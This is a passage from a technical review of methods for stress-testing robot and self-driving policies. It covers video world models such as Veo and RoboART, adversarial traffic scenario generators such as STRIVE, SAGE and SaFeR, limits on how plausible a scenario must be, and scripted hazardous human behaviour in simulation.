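Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person close to the table made little difference. The drop was surprising because the demonstrations had included many object positions, which might have been expected to prepare the policy for a small change in height. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would lower the success rate much more than the person would. To imitate the new height, the team enlarged the part of the image that showed the table. The published instruction for this edit also recolours the mat, so the colour may account for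 some of the predicted drop.

Across all twelve changes, the predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 0.10 for the hybrid policy and 0.19 for the diffusion policy. The rank correlations between predicted and measured success were 0.8 and 0.7 respectively, where 1 means a perfect ordering. The paper describes both errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials, but this seems true only for the hybrid policy. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, a measurement from 20 trials will be off by about 0.09 on average, so an error of 0.19 is about twice what noise alone would produce.

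The team also ran the anomaly detector on real photographs of the changed scenes, which removes any error due to editing. The average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, so the predictions were no more accurate than with edited images, and were less accurate for the hybrid policy. Majumdar and colleagues note that they had only about 20 real photographs per change, compared with 100 edited ones. Noise in both the predictions and the measurements would explain an average error of up to about 0.13. The remaining error suggests that unfamiliarity is an imperfect predictor of failure, and that the hybrid policy's error of 0.10 with edited images may have been partly luck.

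The accuracy of the predictions also depends on the program's settings. For the hybrid policy, the program compared each image with its 5 nearest neighbours among 3,000 training images. For the diffusion policy, it used the 10 nearest among 500. The diffusion policy has a far larger embedding, and predictions for it were better with fewer training images or more neighbours. A tester with no real trials to compare against would not know which settings to choose.

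### Using the predictions to collect data

Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 new demonstrations for the hybrid policy under each of the three changes that RoboART predicted would be worst: blue light, the changed table height and a blue table covering. This took about an hour per change. They trained the policy further on a mixture of old and new data, and its success rate under these changes rose by a factor of two to seven. It also rose by a factor of two to five under the other colours of light and table covering, for which there were no new demonstrations.

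These are large gains for three hours of data collection, although a sevenfold increase requires a low starting point, such as 10% rising to 70%. The experiment did not include a comparison with the same number of demonstrations collected under randomly chosen changes, so it does not show that the predictions chose the best data. Training with blue light also helped with red and green light, so another choice might have worked nearly as well.

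### What the first photograph leaves out

RoboART uses only photographs from the start of each run, so it cannot detect problems that appear later. A heavy can, for example, may look exactly like a light one until the robot tries to lift it. RoboART can also predict failures that do not occur when a scene looks unfamiliar but causes the policy no trouble. A policy might grasp every object on a purple table covering even if it was never trained on one.

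Bad edits can also make a scene look unfamiliar. When the program adds coloured light, it leaves the objects' shadows unchanged. It also edits the overhead and wrist camera images separately, so the same trash can may have a different shape in each. The policy could respond to these inconsistencies, which would never occur on a real table.

The team suggests editing images from several moments in each run. But the later images show where the arm went in the ordinary scene. If the policy would have reached for the laptop instead of the block, editing the old images won't reveal this. The program has to generate new images that follow from the policy's own actions.

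### Generating a whole run as video

An action-conditioned video model, also called a world model, predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. To test a policy, researchers give it a starting image and an instruction, and it chooses its first movements. The video model generates images of the result, the policy uses them to choose its next movements, and this repeats until the run ends.

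*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such study of changed scenes and safety described here. The Google DeepMind team further trained Veo 2, a general video generator, on recordings of robots doing many kinds of task. Their two-armed robot has four cameras, so the model generates all four views together as tiles of one large picture, which helps keep them consistent.

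The team tested eight versions of a vision-language-action model on five tasks, such as putting a bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including some with instructions that were misspelled or in another language. Each generated video lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot succeeded. Across the whole study, the team compared the videos with more than 1,600 real trials.

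The video model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low. The team measured the quality of the rankings with the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\ \lvert R_i - R_j\rvert \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{the video model puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\}$$

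Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 70%, 60% and 30%, and the video model predicts 40%, 45% and 10%. The model ranks the first two in the wrong order. Their real rates differ by 0.10, so each contributes 0.10 and the third policy contributes nothing. The MMRV is $0.20/3 \approx 0.07$, a good score, although every prediction is at least 15 percentage points too low. The usual correlation coefficient is also insensitive to such errors. If the predictions were exactly half the real rates, both measures would be perfect. A developer can therefore use the model to choose between two policies, but should not treat its predicted success rates as estimates of the real ones.

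### Changed scenes and safety tests

The team tested unfamiliar conditions by editing the overhead photograph, as RoboART does, then using another version of Veo to generate matching views for the other three cameras. Each edit added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object that the robot had to handle. The team also built each scene on a real table to check the predictions.

For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the new object most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares only four kinds of change. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time. Across five policies, predictions also correlated strongly with real results under each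 kind of change, but less so for new objects, where all the policies did badly and were hard to tell apart.

The videos also showed how the policy failed, whereas RoboART could only have flagged a scene as unfamiliar. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, which had appeared in its training data.

For the safety tests, the team generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a scene only if recognising the danger required both the picture and the instruction. A request to pour bleach on a computer would not have qualified, because a filter could reject it without running the policy. In one scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand beside the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot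 behaved in the same unsafe way.

These examples show that the method can find real hazards before anyone is at risk. The study does not report what share of the generated scenes led to unsafe behaviour, or how many of the unsafe videos would have been false alarms. Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that the model has difficulty with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Eight seconds is also too short for many household tasks, and keeping the four views consistent for a minute or more remains unsolved.

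### What a video model has to get right

A video used to test a policy has to show what the robot's actions would really have caused. *ProWorld* (2026) uses the term "interaction hallucination" for a typical error in which the gripper misses an object but the next images show it lifting the object anyway. The result looks natural, so a viewer may not notice the error and a measure of picture quality may not detect it.

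Such errors mostly make policies look better than they are. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared an earlier video model with a physics simulator under 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. The predicted success rate was roughly 0.919 times the true rate plus 0.087, so a policy that succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. The paper's improved model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of its video models made tasks too easy, although it had only five real runs per policy and task. One likely reason is that robot recordings mostly show successful demonstrations, so the models have seen few missed grasps. Veo's predictions instead made policies look worse than they were. This wastes testers' time on false failures but is less dangerous than hiding real ones.

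Ma and colleagues studied what makes a video model reliable for this purpose. They gathered 324,000 short generated segments from a public competition, joined 20 to 30 at a time into complete runs, and had people score each run from 0 to 3, with two points for a correct outcome and one for a realistic picture. Some standard measures of video quality were misleading. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45 with the human scores, because a model that ignores the robot's actions and generates a still picture has a perfectly stable background.

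How the model received the actions also made a large difference. Ma and colleagues measured how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path. A model with no information about the actions scored 0.158, and one that received them through cross-attention, a common method, scored only 0.162. The score rose to 0.353 when the team drew the planned movements as images and combined them with the model's video input. The cross-attention model had the robot's actions but made almost no use of them, so a careful policy and a reckless one might have produced similar videos.

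Errors also accumulate because the model generates each segment from images it generated earlier. Some models produced plausible images at first, but within 40 seconds the camera position or the identities of objects became inconsistent. Giving one of the models a memory of the first image and earlier segments made its images much closer to the real recordings throughout.

The paper concludes that following actions over long runs matters more than realistic pictures. Its statistics only partly support this, since measures of visual fidelity had the highest average correlation with the human scores, at 0.78. But one of the three points in the human scores was for picture quality, which makes some correlation inevitable. GigaAI built both the benchmark and the model that did best on it, so that ranking needs independent confirmation.

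A video model can predict the right success rate while getting the failures wrong. Suppose a real robot drops the cup in three runs out of ten, while the generated robot misses the cup in three out of ten. The success rates match, but a developer who trusted the videos would work on the robot's aim instead of its grip. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore compares the kinds of failure, the stage of the task at which they happen and the conditions that separate failure from success.

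### Telling the robot's failures from the video model's

Because stress tests look for rare events, even a fairly accurate video model can produce mostly false failures. Suppose a policy really fails in 50 of 1,000 scenes. The video model shows 40 of these failures, but it also shows failures in 95 (10%) of the other 950 scenes. Only 40 of the 135 apparent failures (about 30%) are real, and the tester misses the other 10 real failures.

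An automatic search would make this worse, because it would exploit the video model's errors just as it exploits flaws in a physics simulator. RoboART and the Veo study largely avoid this problem because they test a limited set of scenes instead of searching for the lowest score. Even if a video model's results match real tests of familiar policies, that offers little assurance about a new policy. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a new policy may reach unfamiliar situations or exploit an error in the video model. *GreenWAM* (2026) reports a related problem with unfamiliar scenes in a policy that also predicts video of its own actions. In ordinary scenes, its predictions were correct in 19 of 20 failed runs. In altered scenes, 13 of 20 failures involved a wrong prediction or the robot going for the wrong object.

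*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests self-driving cars by planning a dangerous manoeuvre for another car, such as cutting in, and generating video of it for six cameras. It keeps a scene only if the tested car could stay safe by following its original path. As a useful check, it also runs the ordinary driving scenes through the same generator without any dangerous manoeuvre. The table shows how often each driving model planned a path that led to a collision.

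| Driving model | Original video | Regenerated video | Dangerous manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

Regenerating the video raised the collision rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points, while the manoeuvres raised it by 0.9 to 6.7 points, so most of the failures seem to come from the other car's behaviour. The check would miss errors that occur only when another car is unusually close, since ordinary scenes contain few such moments. The generated video also does not change in response to the driving model's decisions, so errors cannot build up as they do with a robot arm.

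A tester can replay a robot arm's recorded movements in the video model and compare the generated video with the real recording. The recordings should include failures, because a model that turns every missed grasp into a successful one would pass a test on successes alone. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network on such comparisons to estimate how unreliable each eight-frame clip is. The network learns from both successful and failed runs so that it does not mistake a dropped cup for a video error. Replaying recordings is still an easier test than letting the policy react to generated images. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) notes that different video models can lead the same policy to take different actions.

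Video generators start from random noise, so a tester can also generate the same run several times. A failure that appears in only one of ten videos may be a random error by the generator, but one that appears in all ten is worth investigating. Repeating the run cannot reveal mistakes the generator makes every time, such as letting the gripper pass through a thin handle.

As with physics simulators, the strongest check is to repeat the test on a real robot. Testers should rebuild some of the scenes in which the robot succeeded in the generated video as well as some in which it failed, because only the apparent successes can reveal failures that the video model missed. Props limit what these tests can show, since a rubber hand can show that the gripper would touch a person but will not pull away as a real hand might.

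## Keeping generated scenarios plausible

Rebuilding a scene on a real table shows that the scene is possible, but not that a robot will ever encounter it. When Zhang and colleagues laid a knife on the object that a robot had to move, the robot picked up the knife. A developer would still want to know how often people leave knives there. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes balancing the exposure of failures against the validity of scenarios as the central challenge in generating dangerous traffic scenes. It uses "valid" to mean both physically plausible and able to occur in practice. Researchers often merge these two different requirements with two others.

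### Four meanings of "realistic"

"Realistic" can mean that a scenario is physically possible, statistically likely, recognisable to people as normal, or feasible, which means that a competent policy could still complete the task safely. The itch-scratching robot is an example of how a scenario can meet some of these criteria but not others.

A person could trace figures of eight with one elbow for the whole run. That is physically possible, but hardly anyone would do it.

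A scenario's likelihood depends on the model used to calculate it, and a model can assign a high likelihood to an impossible scenario. For example, a model might learn where mugs and bowls usually stand on kitchen tables but treat their positions as independent. If both usually stand in the middle, the model's most likely layout puts them in the same place.

A person with muscle spasms may jerk an arm several times in a session. A robot that serves such people is likely to encounter this movement, but an observer unfamiliar with the condition might mistake it for a simulator error. Everyone recognises a sneeze, by contrast, but very few 15-second runs would include one.

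The person may also rest a hand over the itch for the whole run. People often do this and it looks normal, but no robot could scratch the spot without pushing the hand away.

Published definitions combine these requirements in different ways. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines a natural traffic scene as one that obeys vehicle dynamics and traffic rules, and in which road users interact smoothly. It lists head-on and T-shaped collisions among the "counter-intuitive" results of generators that ignore naturalness. But such crashes do happen on real roads, so a scene that looks wrong to an engineer can still be worth testing. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates the requirements more clearly. It defines a useful test as one that carries a high risk of collision, remains solvable for a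 competent driver and contains human-like movement.

### Hard limits and penalties

The simplest way to keep scenarios physically possible is to enforce physical constraints when generating them. Bhatt and colleagues repair layouts by moving overlapping packages apart before the simulation starts. In traffic scenarios, the adversary often controls only a car's acceleration and turning rate. The program then computes the car's path with a kinematic bicycle model, a simple formula that prevents the car from jumping sideways.

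Cui and colleagues let their adversary choose from 63 accelerations, between −5 and 5 metres per second squared, and 63 turning rates, for a total of 3,969 possible actions. A hard limit on acceleration can exclude real behaviour. A car can brake at 8 metres per second squared or more on a dry road, so this adversary can never make the car ahead do a full emergency stop.

They limit likelihood in a similar way. A network trained on recorded traffic gives each action a probability, and the adversary may choose only among the 20 most likely. This limit applies to each decision separately, so it can allow very unlikely sequences, although the paper states that it guarantees realism. If one action always has a probability of 81% and the other 19 have 1% each, the adversary can pick a 1% action ten times in a row, over five seconds, without breaking the limit. That sequence has a probability of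 $0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$, compared with about 12% for taking the most likely action every time.

A penalty avoids this problem if it adds up over the run, as the likelihood reward in adaptive stress testing does. Hao and colleagues base the penalty on a model trained to imitate recorded drivers, so the adversary loses reward when its choices diverge from the model's. But if the reward for a crash outweighs the penalty, the adversary can still choose a very strange movement to cause one.

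### Searching among realistic movements

Instead of restricting the search, a tester can search over the inputs to a generative model trained on real recordings. The model turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a scenario. Rempe, Philion and colleagues use such a model in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* to test planners, the programs that decide where a self-driving car goes. Their method, STRIVE, adjusts latent vectors instead of moving the cars directly.

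The model uses a map and two seconds of recorded traffic to predict the next six seconds. Each car has its own latent vector. Training produces a decoder, which turns the vectors into movements, and a probability distribution that shows which vectors correspond to ordinary driving. A bicycle model converts the decoder's output into paths, so even an unlikely vector gives a path a car could physically follow.

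STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and adjusts the vectors of all the other cars to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{prior}} + L_{\text{init}} + L_{\text{coll}}$$

The first term falls as another car gets closer to the tested one. $L_{\text{prior}}$ rises as the vectors become less likely, and $L_{\text{init}}$ rises as they move away from the recorded scene. $L_{\text{coll}}$ penalises the other cars for hitting each other or leaving the road. The program treats the planner as a black box, so it fits one more latent vector to imitate the planner's path and calculates gradients from this imitation.

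The likelihood penalty caused a problem. The recordings contain no collisions, and with a strong penalty the team found it difficult to make any car hit the planner's. They therefore weaken the penalty for whichever car is closest to a collision. Simplified to a single moment, the weight of car $i$ in the attack is

$$\delta_i = \frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

where $d_i$ is its distance from the tested car, and the program multiplies its likelihood penalty by $1-\delta_i$. With three cars at distances of 1, 4 and 10, the nearest has a weight of 95% and keeps only 5% of its penalty. The other two keep 95% and nearly 100%. The surrounding traffic therefore stays ordinary, while the car that causes the crash is almost exempt from the standard.

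One of the planners the team tested, which follows fixed rules, crashed in 1.2% of the recorded scenes and in 27.4% of the same scenes after STRIVE altered them. The 27.4% is best read as an attack success rate, partly because the team picked starting scenes that seemed likely to lead to a crash.

To test whether the learned model helped, the team also ran a search without it that directly adjusted the acceleration of one car chosen in advance. They compared the scenes in which both methods caused a crash with a car that replayed its recorded path. The adversary's average acceleration was 0.98 metres per second squared with STRIVE and 2.00 without the model. It ran off the drivable area in 10.8% of STRIVE's scenes and 16.5% of the others. STRIVE's paths were also much more likely under its own traffic model, but that is weak evidence because STRIVE partly optimises for this likelihood. The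 distance to the most similar recorded path is a fairer measure, and it was 0.72 metres with STRIVE and 0.97 without the model.

### Whether anyone could have avoided the crash

Even when every car drives plausibly, the tested car can be unable to avoid a crash, for example if several cars close in on it from different sides. After finding a crash, STRIVE therefore keeps the other cars on their paths and tries to adjust the tested car's vector so that it avoids the collision while still driving plausibly. If this fails, STRIVE discards the scene.

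The second search found a solution for 86.8% of the rule-based planner's crashes. In the comparison between STRIVE and the simpler search, the second search solved 83.5% of STRIVE's scenes and 73.4% of the simpler search's scenes. Crashes from behind were the least likely to have a solution, often because the driver behind had been negligent.

These solutions rely on hindsight, because the search can use everything the other cars will do over the next six seconds. If a person suddenly swings an arm into the gripper of an assistive robot, moving the gripper away a second earlier would have avoided the contact, but a competent policy may have had no reason to move it. A solution therefore proves only that a safe path existed. A failed search doesn't prove that there was none, since the search may have missed it.

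Feasibility should also not depend on what the tested policy can do. The rule-based planner cannot change lanes, and it could not avoid most head-on and rear crashes however the team adjusted its settings. Counting only the crashes the planner could avoid would have excluded the scenes that exposed this flaw.

Cui and colleagues check feasibility at every decision instead of at the end. They use the largest feasible region, the set of states from which at least one policy could still avoid a collision:

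$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t} h(s_t), \qquad S^* = \{s : V^*(s) \le 0\}$$

Here $h$ is −1 while the two cars are a safe distance apart and a large positive number when they are too close. For each policy $\pi$, the maximum is the value of $h$ at the worst moment of the run, and the minimum is the lowest of these values across all policies. $V^*$ is therefore negative only if some policy stays safe throughout. A gripper that is moving at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at no more than 2.5 metres per second squared needs 5 centimetres to stop. If braking is the only option, a hand that appears 8 centimetres ahead is inside the region and one that appears 3 centimetres ahead is outside it.

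Nobody can try every policy, so the team trained a network to estimate $V^*$ from 300,000 simulated interactions. The adversary takes whichever of its 20 permitted actions brings it closest to the tested car without leaving the region. If every action would leave the region, it takes the one with the lowest $V^*$. Cui and colleagues report that this leaves more crashes avoidable than earlier methods do. However, $h$ measures only the distance to the adversary's car, so it does not rule out an escape across a crowded pavement. *FREA* (2024) had already used the same region to limit an adversary, and reported many near misses and fewer unavoidable collisions.

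### Staying close to the training data

Traffic researchers can learn what is likely from large collections of recorded driving, but the likelihood of a particular mug shape is harder to estimate. A tester can instead limit how far generated objects may drift from a set of known ones. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) does this with a method called DRAGEN. The method uses difficult objects to train a grasping policy, but the same limit would work in a test.

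The limit is a Wasserstein ball. The Wasserstein distance between two collections of objects is the smallest average change to the objects that turns one collection into the other. In Ren and Majumdar's example, the objects differ only in length. A collection with lengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre is 1 metre away from one spread between 1 and 2 metres, and 2 metres away from one spread between 2 and 3 metres. A measure based only on overlap would not distinguish between the two cases, because neither pair overlaps.

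The ball contains every collection $P$ within a distance $\rho$ of the training data $P_0$:

$$\{P : W(P, P_0) \le \rho\}$$

Suppose the training data consist of four mugs, and $\rho$ allows an average change of half a centimetre in the width of the opening. The adversary can narrow every opening by half a centimetre, or it can narrow one by two centimetres and leave the others unchanged. The ball limits only the average change, so it doesn't guarantee that every generated mug looks like a real one.

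Real objects differ in more than one dimension, so DRAGEN measures distances between latent vectors. One network compresses each object into a vector of 128 numbers and rebuilds the object's shape from it. Another uses the same vector to predict how badly the policy will do, and training keeps this prediction from changing abruptly between nearby vectors. This is meant to make distance reflect differences that matter for grasping, such as shape, rather than irrelevant ones, such as colour.

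Searching the whole ball would take too much computation, so the program replaces the limit with a price $\lambda$ on distance. Starting from the vector $z_0$ of a known object, it looks for

$$\max_z \ \tilde{C}(z) - \lambda \lVert z - z_0 \rVert$$

where $\tilde{C}$ is the predicted cost. Moving further from the known object pays only while the predicted cost rises by more than $\lambda$ per unit of distance. Ren and Majumdar also stop the search once the predicted cost has risen by a set fraction of its range, 10% for grasping. In practice, then, the program limits how much harder an object becomes rather than enforcing a fixed distance.

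The grasping policy started with 255 objects. The team compared DRAGEN with adding objects made of randomly joined simple shapes, adding objects from EGAD (a published set of mostly unrealistic grasping objects) and adding none. They then tested three policies from each method on a real arm with 40 common objects. The table shows the results of one simulated test on unseen objects and of the real trials.

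| Added training objects | Success in simulation | Successes on the real arm, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 87.7% | 116 |
| EGAD | 83.1% | 109 |
| Randomly joined shapes | 81.4% | 108 |
| None | 74.8% | 101 |

DRAGEN clearly did better than adding no objects. Its lead over random shapes on the real arm is less certain, because two equally good methods would differ by at least eight successes about 7% of the time, even if the attempts were independent. The unrealistic objects also helped, so a training object does not have to be plausible to be useful. Policies trained with and without added objects failed on a wooden cube almost as wide as the gripper, which may have been due more to the gripper than to the training.

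Ren and Majumdar also measured what happens when the changes are too large. In a simulated task, a pendulum with a camera had to swing itself upright using its view of a handwritten digit. On unfamiliar handwriting, the policy scored 0.73 without generated images. With them, it scored 0.79 when the program raised the predicted cost by 5% of its range, and 0.84 at 20%. At 50%, where the images were most difficult, the score fell to 0.51, lower than with no generated images.

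### What a weighted objective cannot find

Many of these methods combine difficulty and realism in a single score. If $A(x)$ is the adversarialness of scenario $x$ and $N(x)$ is its naturalness, the usual weighted objective is

$$S_w(x) = w\,A(x) + (1-w)\,N(x)$$

with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. It seems to let the tester choose any balance between the two, but some good scenarios never win. Suppose that in scenario A the person throws an elbow at the gripper, in B they stretch an arm, and in C they sit almost still.

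| Scenario | Adversarialness | Naturalness | Score at $w=0.4$ | Score at $w=0.5$ | Score at $w=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.475 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

B beats A only if $w$ is below about 0.47, and it beats C only if $w$ is above about 0.53, so B never ranks first at any weight. B is still on the natural-adversarial frontier, because A is less natural and C does less damage. But on a graph of the two scores, B lies just below the straight line from A to C, and a point below such a line never has the highest weighted sum.

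The tester can solve the problem by setting a minimum naturalness. With a minimum of 0.4, A is excluded and B is the most damaging scenario left, with a damage score of 0.5 compared with 0.1 for C.

An even random mix of A and C averages 0.5 on both measures, slightly better than B, and may be enough for a team that cares only about averages. But the person would fling an elbow in half of the mix's runs and sit almost still in the other half, so none of the runs would test what the robot does when a person stretches.

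### Steering between two generators

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, object to weighted sums for another reason. A scenario in which a car drives through a building is invalid, but in a weighted sum, a severe enough crash can outweigh the penalty. In their scoring, a crash a quarter of the way through the run earns 7.5 points and a miss by 5 metres earns 0.37, so a search can score much higher by sending a car across the pavement to cause a crash.

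The SAGE method puts obeying the map ahead of adversarialness and realism. It uses a network trained to predict how cars move to generate 32 possible paths for one car near the tested one, then ranks the paths in pairs. A path that stays on the road and avoids other vehicles always ranks above one that doesn't. If both paths are valid, SAGE compares their weighted scores for adversarialness and realism, and ignores the pair if the difference is small. It then trains the network to make the higher-ranked path of each pair more likely. After this training, nearly 90% of the generated paths obeyed the map.

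Nie and colleagues call such paths feasible, meaning only that the adversary's car obeys the map. SAGE does not check whether the tested car could avoid the crash, and its score favours early crashes, which are generally harder to avoid.

The team trains two expert generators with opposed preferences. One gives adversarialness a weight of 0.9 and realism 0.1, and the other reverses these weights. To get a generator in between, the program averages the internal parameters of the two networks:

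$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

The tester can then make the scenarios more or less aggressive by changing $\lambda$, without retraining. The two networks can be averaged because they started as copies of the same network and changed only moderately, whereas averaging unrelated networks would usually produce a useless one. In the team's tests, averaging the networks gave a better balance than averaging the generated paths. The average of two good paths can be a bad path, as with the joystick robot whose averaged commands led it into an obstacle.

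The averaged network proposes several paths, and the program picks the one with the highest weighted score. If A, B and C were all among the proposals, it would still never pick B. SAGE can find scenarios like B only when the averaged network doesn't also propose more extreme ones that score higher.

The team compared SAGE with several earlier generators, including CAT, which picks the path most likely to cause a collision, and a simple rule that makes the other car cut in or block the way. The tested car either replayed its recorded path or followed a learned policy that could react. The table shows penalties from the tests with the replayed car, and lower penalties mean more realistic driving.

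| Generator | Attack success, replayed car | Attack success, learned policy | Penalty for unnatural manoeuvres | Penalty for crossing lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 100% | 65.6% | 2.80 | 7.72 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 8.94 | 9.08 |
| SAGE, most realistic | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, balanced | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, most aggressive | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.43 | 1.08 |

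Against the learned policy, SAGE's most aggressive setting caused almost as many crashes as CAT, with much lower penalties. Part of this is expected, because SAGE's training directly reduces the penalty for unnatural manoeuvres. The team also set the realism penalties by hand. They discourage things like spinning on the spot or accelerating at more than about 7 metres per second squared, so they test whether the driving is reasonable, but not whether it is common.

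In a direct comparison with recorded traffic, however, the SAGE setting that is supposed to be the most realistic matched the recorded speeds less closely than the most aggressive setting did. The Wasserstein distance between generated and recorded speeds was 9.3 for the realistic setting, 8.1 for the aggressive one and 7.2 for CAT. Nie and colleagues suggest that SAGE finds coherent behaviour that is rare in the data. That is possible, but the result may also mean that their realism score largely fails to measure how likely the behaviour is.

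The team then trained driving policies against the generators. With SAGE, the attacks became more frequent and more aggressive as training went on. When SAGE generated the test attacks, the policy trained with SAGE crashed in 31% of scenes, compared with 37% for the policy trained with CAT, 33% for the one trained with the simple rule and 44% for the one trained without attacks. When CAT or the simple rule generated the test attacks, the policy trained with that same generator had the lowest crash rate and the policy trained with SAGE had the second lowest. On CAT's attacks, the two rates were 29.8% and 30.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

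SAGE's clearer advantage is over the simple rule. In the SAGE tests, the policy trained on the rule's attacks drove a third more slowly on average than the policy trained on SAGE's, and completed 50% of its route compared with 69%. This is some evidence that training on crude attacks makes a policy too cautious, although the gradual increase in difficulty may also have helped SAGE.

### How strict to be

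Hao and colleagues warn that tests without a standard of naturalness can be ineffective and produce misleading safety reports. A loose standard also wastes developers' time, because they must investigate each failure, even one that nobody will ever cause in practice. Implausible scenarios remain a practical problem, and *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) shows examples in which the earlier generators CAT and SEAL send cars off the map.

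A strict plausibility standard can keep a test from finding the rare cases it is meant to find. Cui and colleagues point out that overly conservative feasibility constraints produce scenarios that are solvable but hardly challenge the policy. A strict likelihood standard has a similar effect.

A plausibility standard that comes from data has the same gaps as the data. STRIVE encountered this problem when its model, trained on traffic without collisions, made collisions hard to generate. The problem could be worse for assistive robots. Suppose 1,000 recorded sessions with an assistive arm include no muscle spasms. By the rule of three, spasms could still occur in up to 0.3% of sessions. A model trained on the recordings would probably treat a spasm as extremely unlikely, and a strict floor on likelihood would exclude it from the test. If the participants were all healthy volunteers, even a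 million more sessions with similar people might not fill the gap.

Two recent methods for generating traffic scenarios start from a collision instead of searching for one. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* begins with a plausible moment of impact and generates the preceding movements backwards in time. *CCFM* (2026) keeps a learned model of ordinary traffic and imposes the collision type as a constraint, instead of adding it to a weighted score. Both still depend on a good choice of collision. An earlier method that began with randomly chosen impacts often produced implausible paths.

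Part of the disagreement comes from applying the same strictness to all four requirements. A tester can be strict about physical possibility, because the robot will never face an impossible scene. Unavoidable failures also belong in a separate list, because retraining the policy will not remove them, although a slower arm or a softer gripper might. People who know the robot's users, such as carers, are well placed to judge whether a movement looks normal.

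Limits on likelihood need to be more flexible, because how much a rare failure matters depends on the harm it does. A developer might reasonably ignore a movement that occurs once in 100,000 sessions if it makes the robot drop a sponge, but not if it makes the gripper hit someone in the face.

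## Simulating difficult human behaviour

A knife on a table stays where the tester puts it, but a person reacts to the robot. If the arm moves towards a package, the person may pull back a hand, and the robot then faces a different scene from the one it was responding to. The next state of the simulation depends on what both of them do:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,\ a_t^{\text{robot}},\ a_t^{\text{human}})$$

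The person's action also depends on the current state, which the robot's earlier actions helped create. The simulation therefore needs a rule for what the person does in every situation the robot might bring about, rather than the list of positions that would be enough for a bottle. Simulated humans differ mainly in how much freedom this rule gives them.

### Recorded and scripted people

The most restricted kind of simulated person replays a recording. A real person made the movements, and they are the same for every policy. But if the recorded person stepped left to let another robot pass, the replayed person steps left even when the tested robot is coming that way. The test may then produce a collision that a real person would have avoided. A replay also cannot show what happens when a person and a robot keep stepping aside in the same direction.

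Scripts are easier to vary. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) searches for dangerous departures from a factory routine. A worker walks to a storage station, picks up a part, waits for a mobile robot to pass, walks back to a robot arm, puts the part down and waits again. With four possible actions at each of the six steps, there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ sequences. The worker's speed and the part's two coordinates on the table can also vary, and with only five values for each of these three parameters, there are 512,000 possible behaviours.

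The program first discards impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking it up. It then counts the basic errors that separate each remaining sequence from the normal one. An error is an added, omitted or replaced action, or a swap of two neighbouring actions. If there are too many sequences to simulate, the program starts with those that contain the fewest errors. In the riskiest ones, it adjusts the speed and the coordinates to raise a risk score:

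$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the robot is moving slowly} \\ e^{-d} & \text{if it is moving fast at a distance } d \text{ from the worker} \\ F/F_{\max} + 1 & \text{if it is moving fast and touches the worker} \end{cases}$$

Here $F$ is the estimated force of the collision and $F_{\max}$ is the limit for that part of the body. A near miss always scores below 1, and a collision at half the limit scores 1.5.

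Such a search can reveal hazards that do not arise in the normal routine. For example, leaving out the first wait is a single error that could send the worker into the mobile robot's path. However, the number of errors is only a rough guide to likelihood, because a worker in a hurry might skip both waits for the same reason, which counts as two errors. The simulated worker also cannot take any action that the script does not include, such as kneeling to pick up a dropped screw.

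### Noisily rational people

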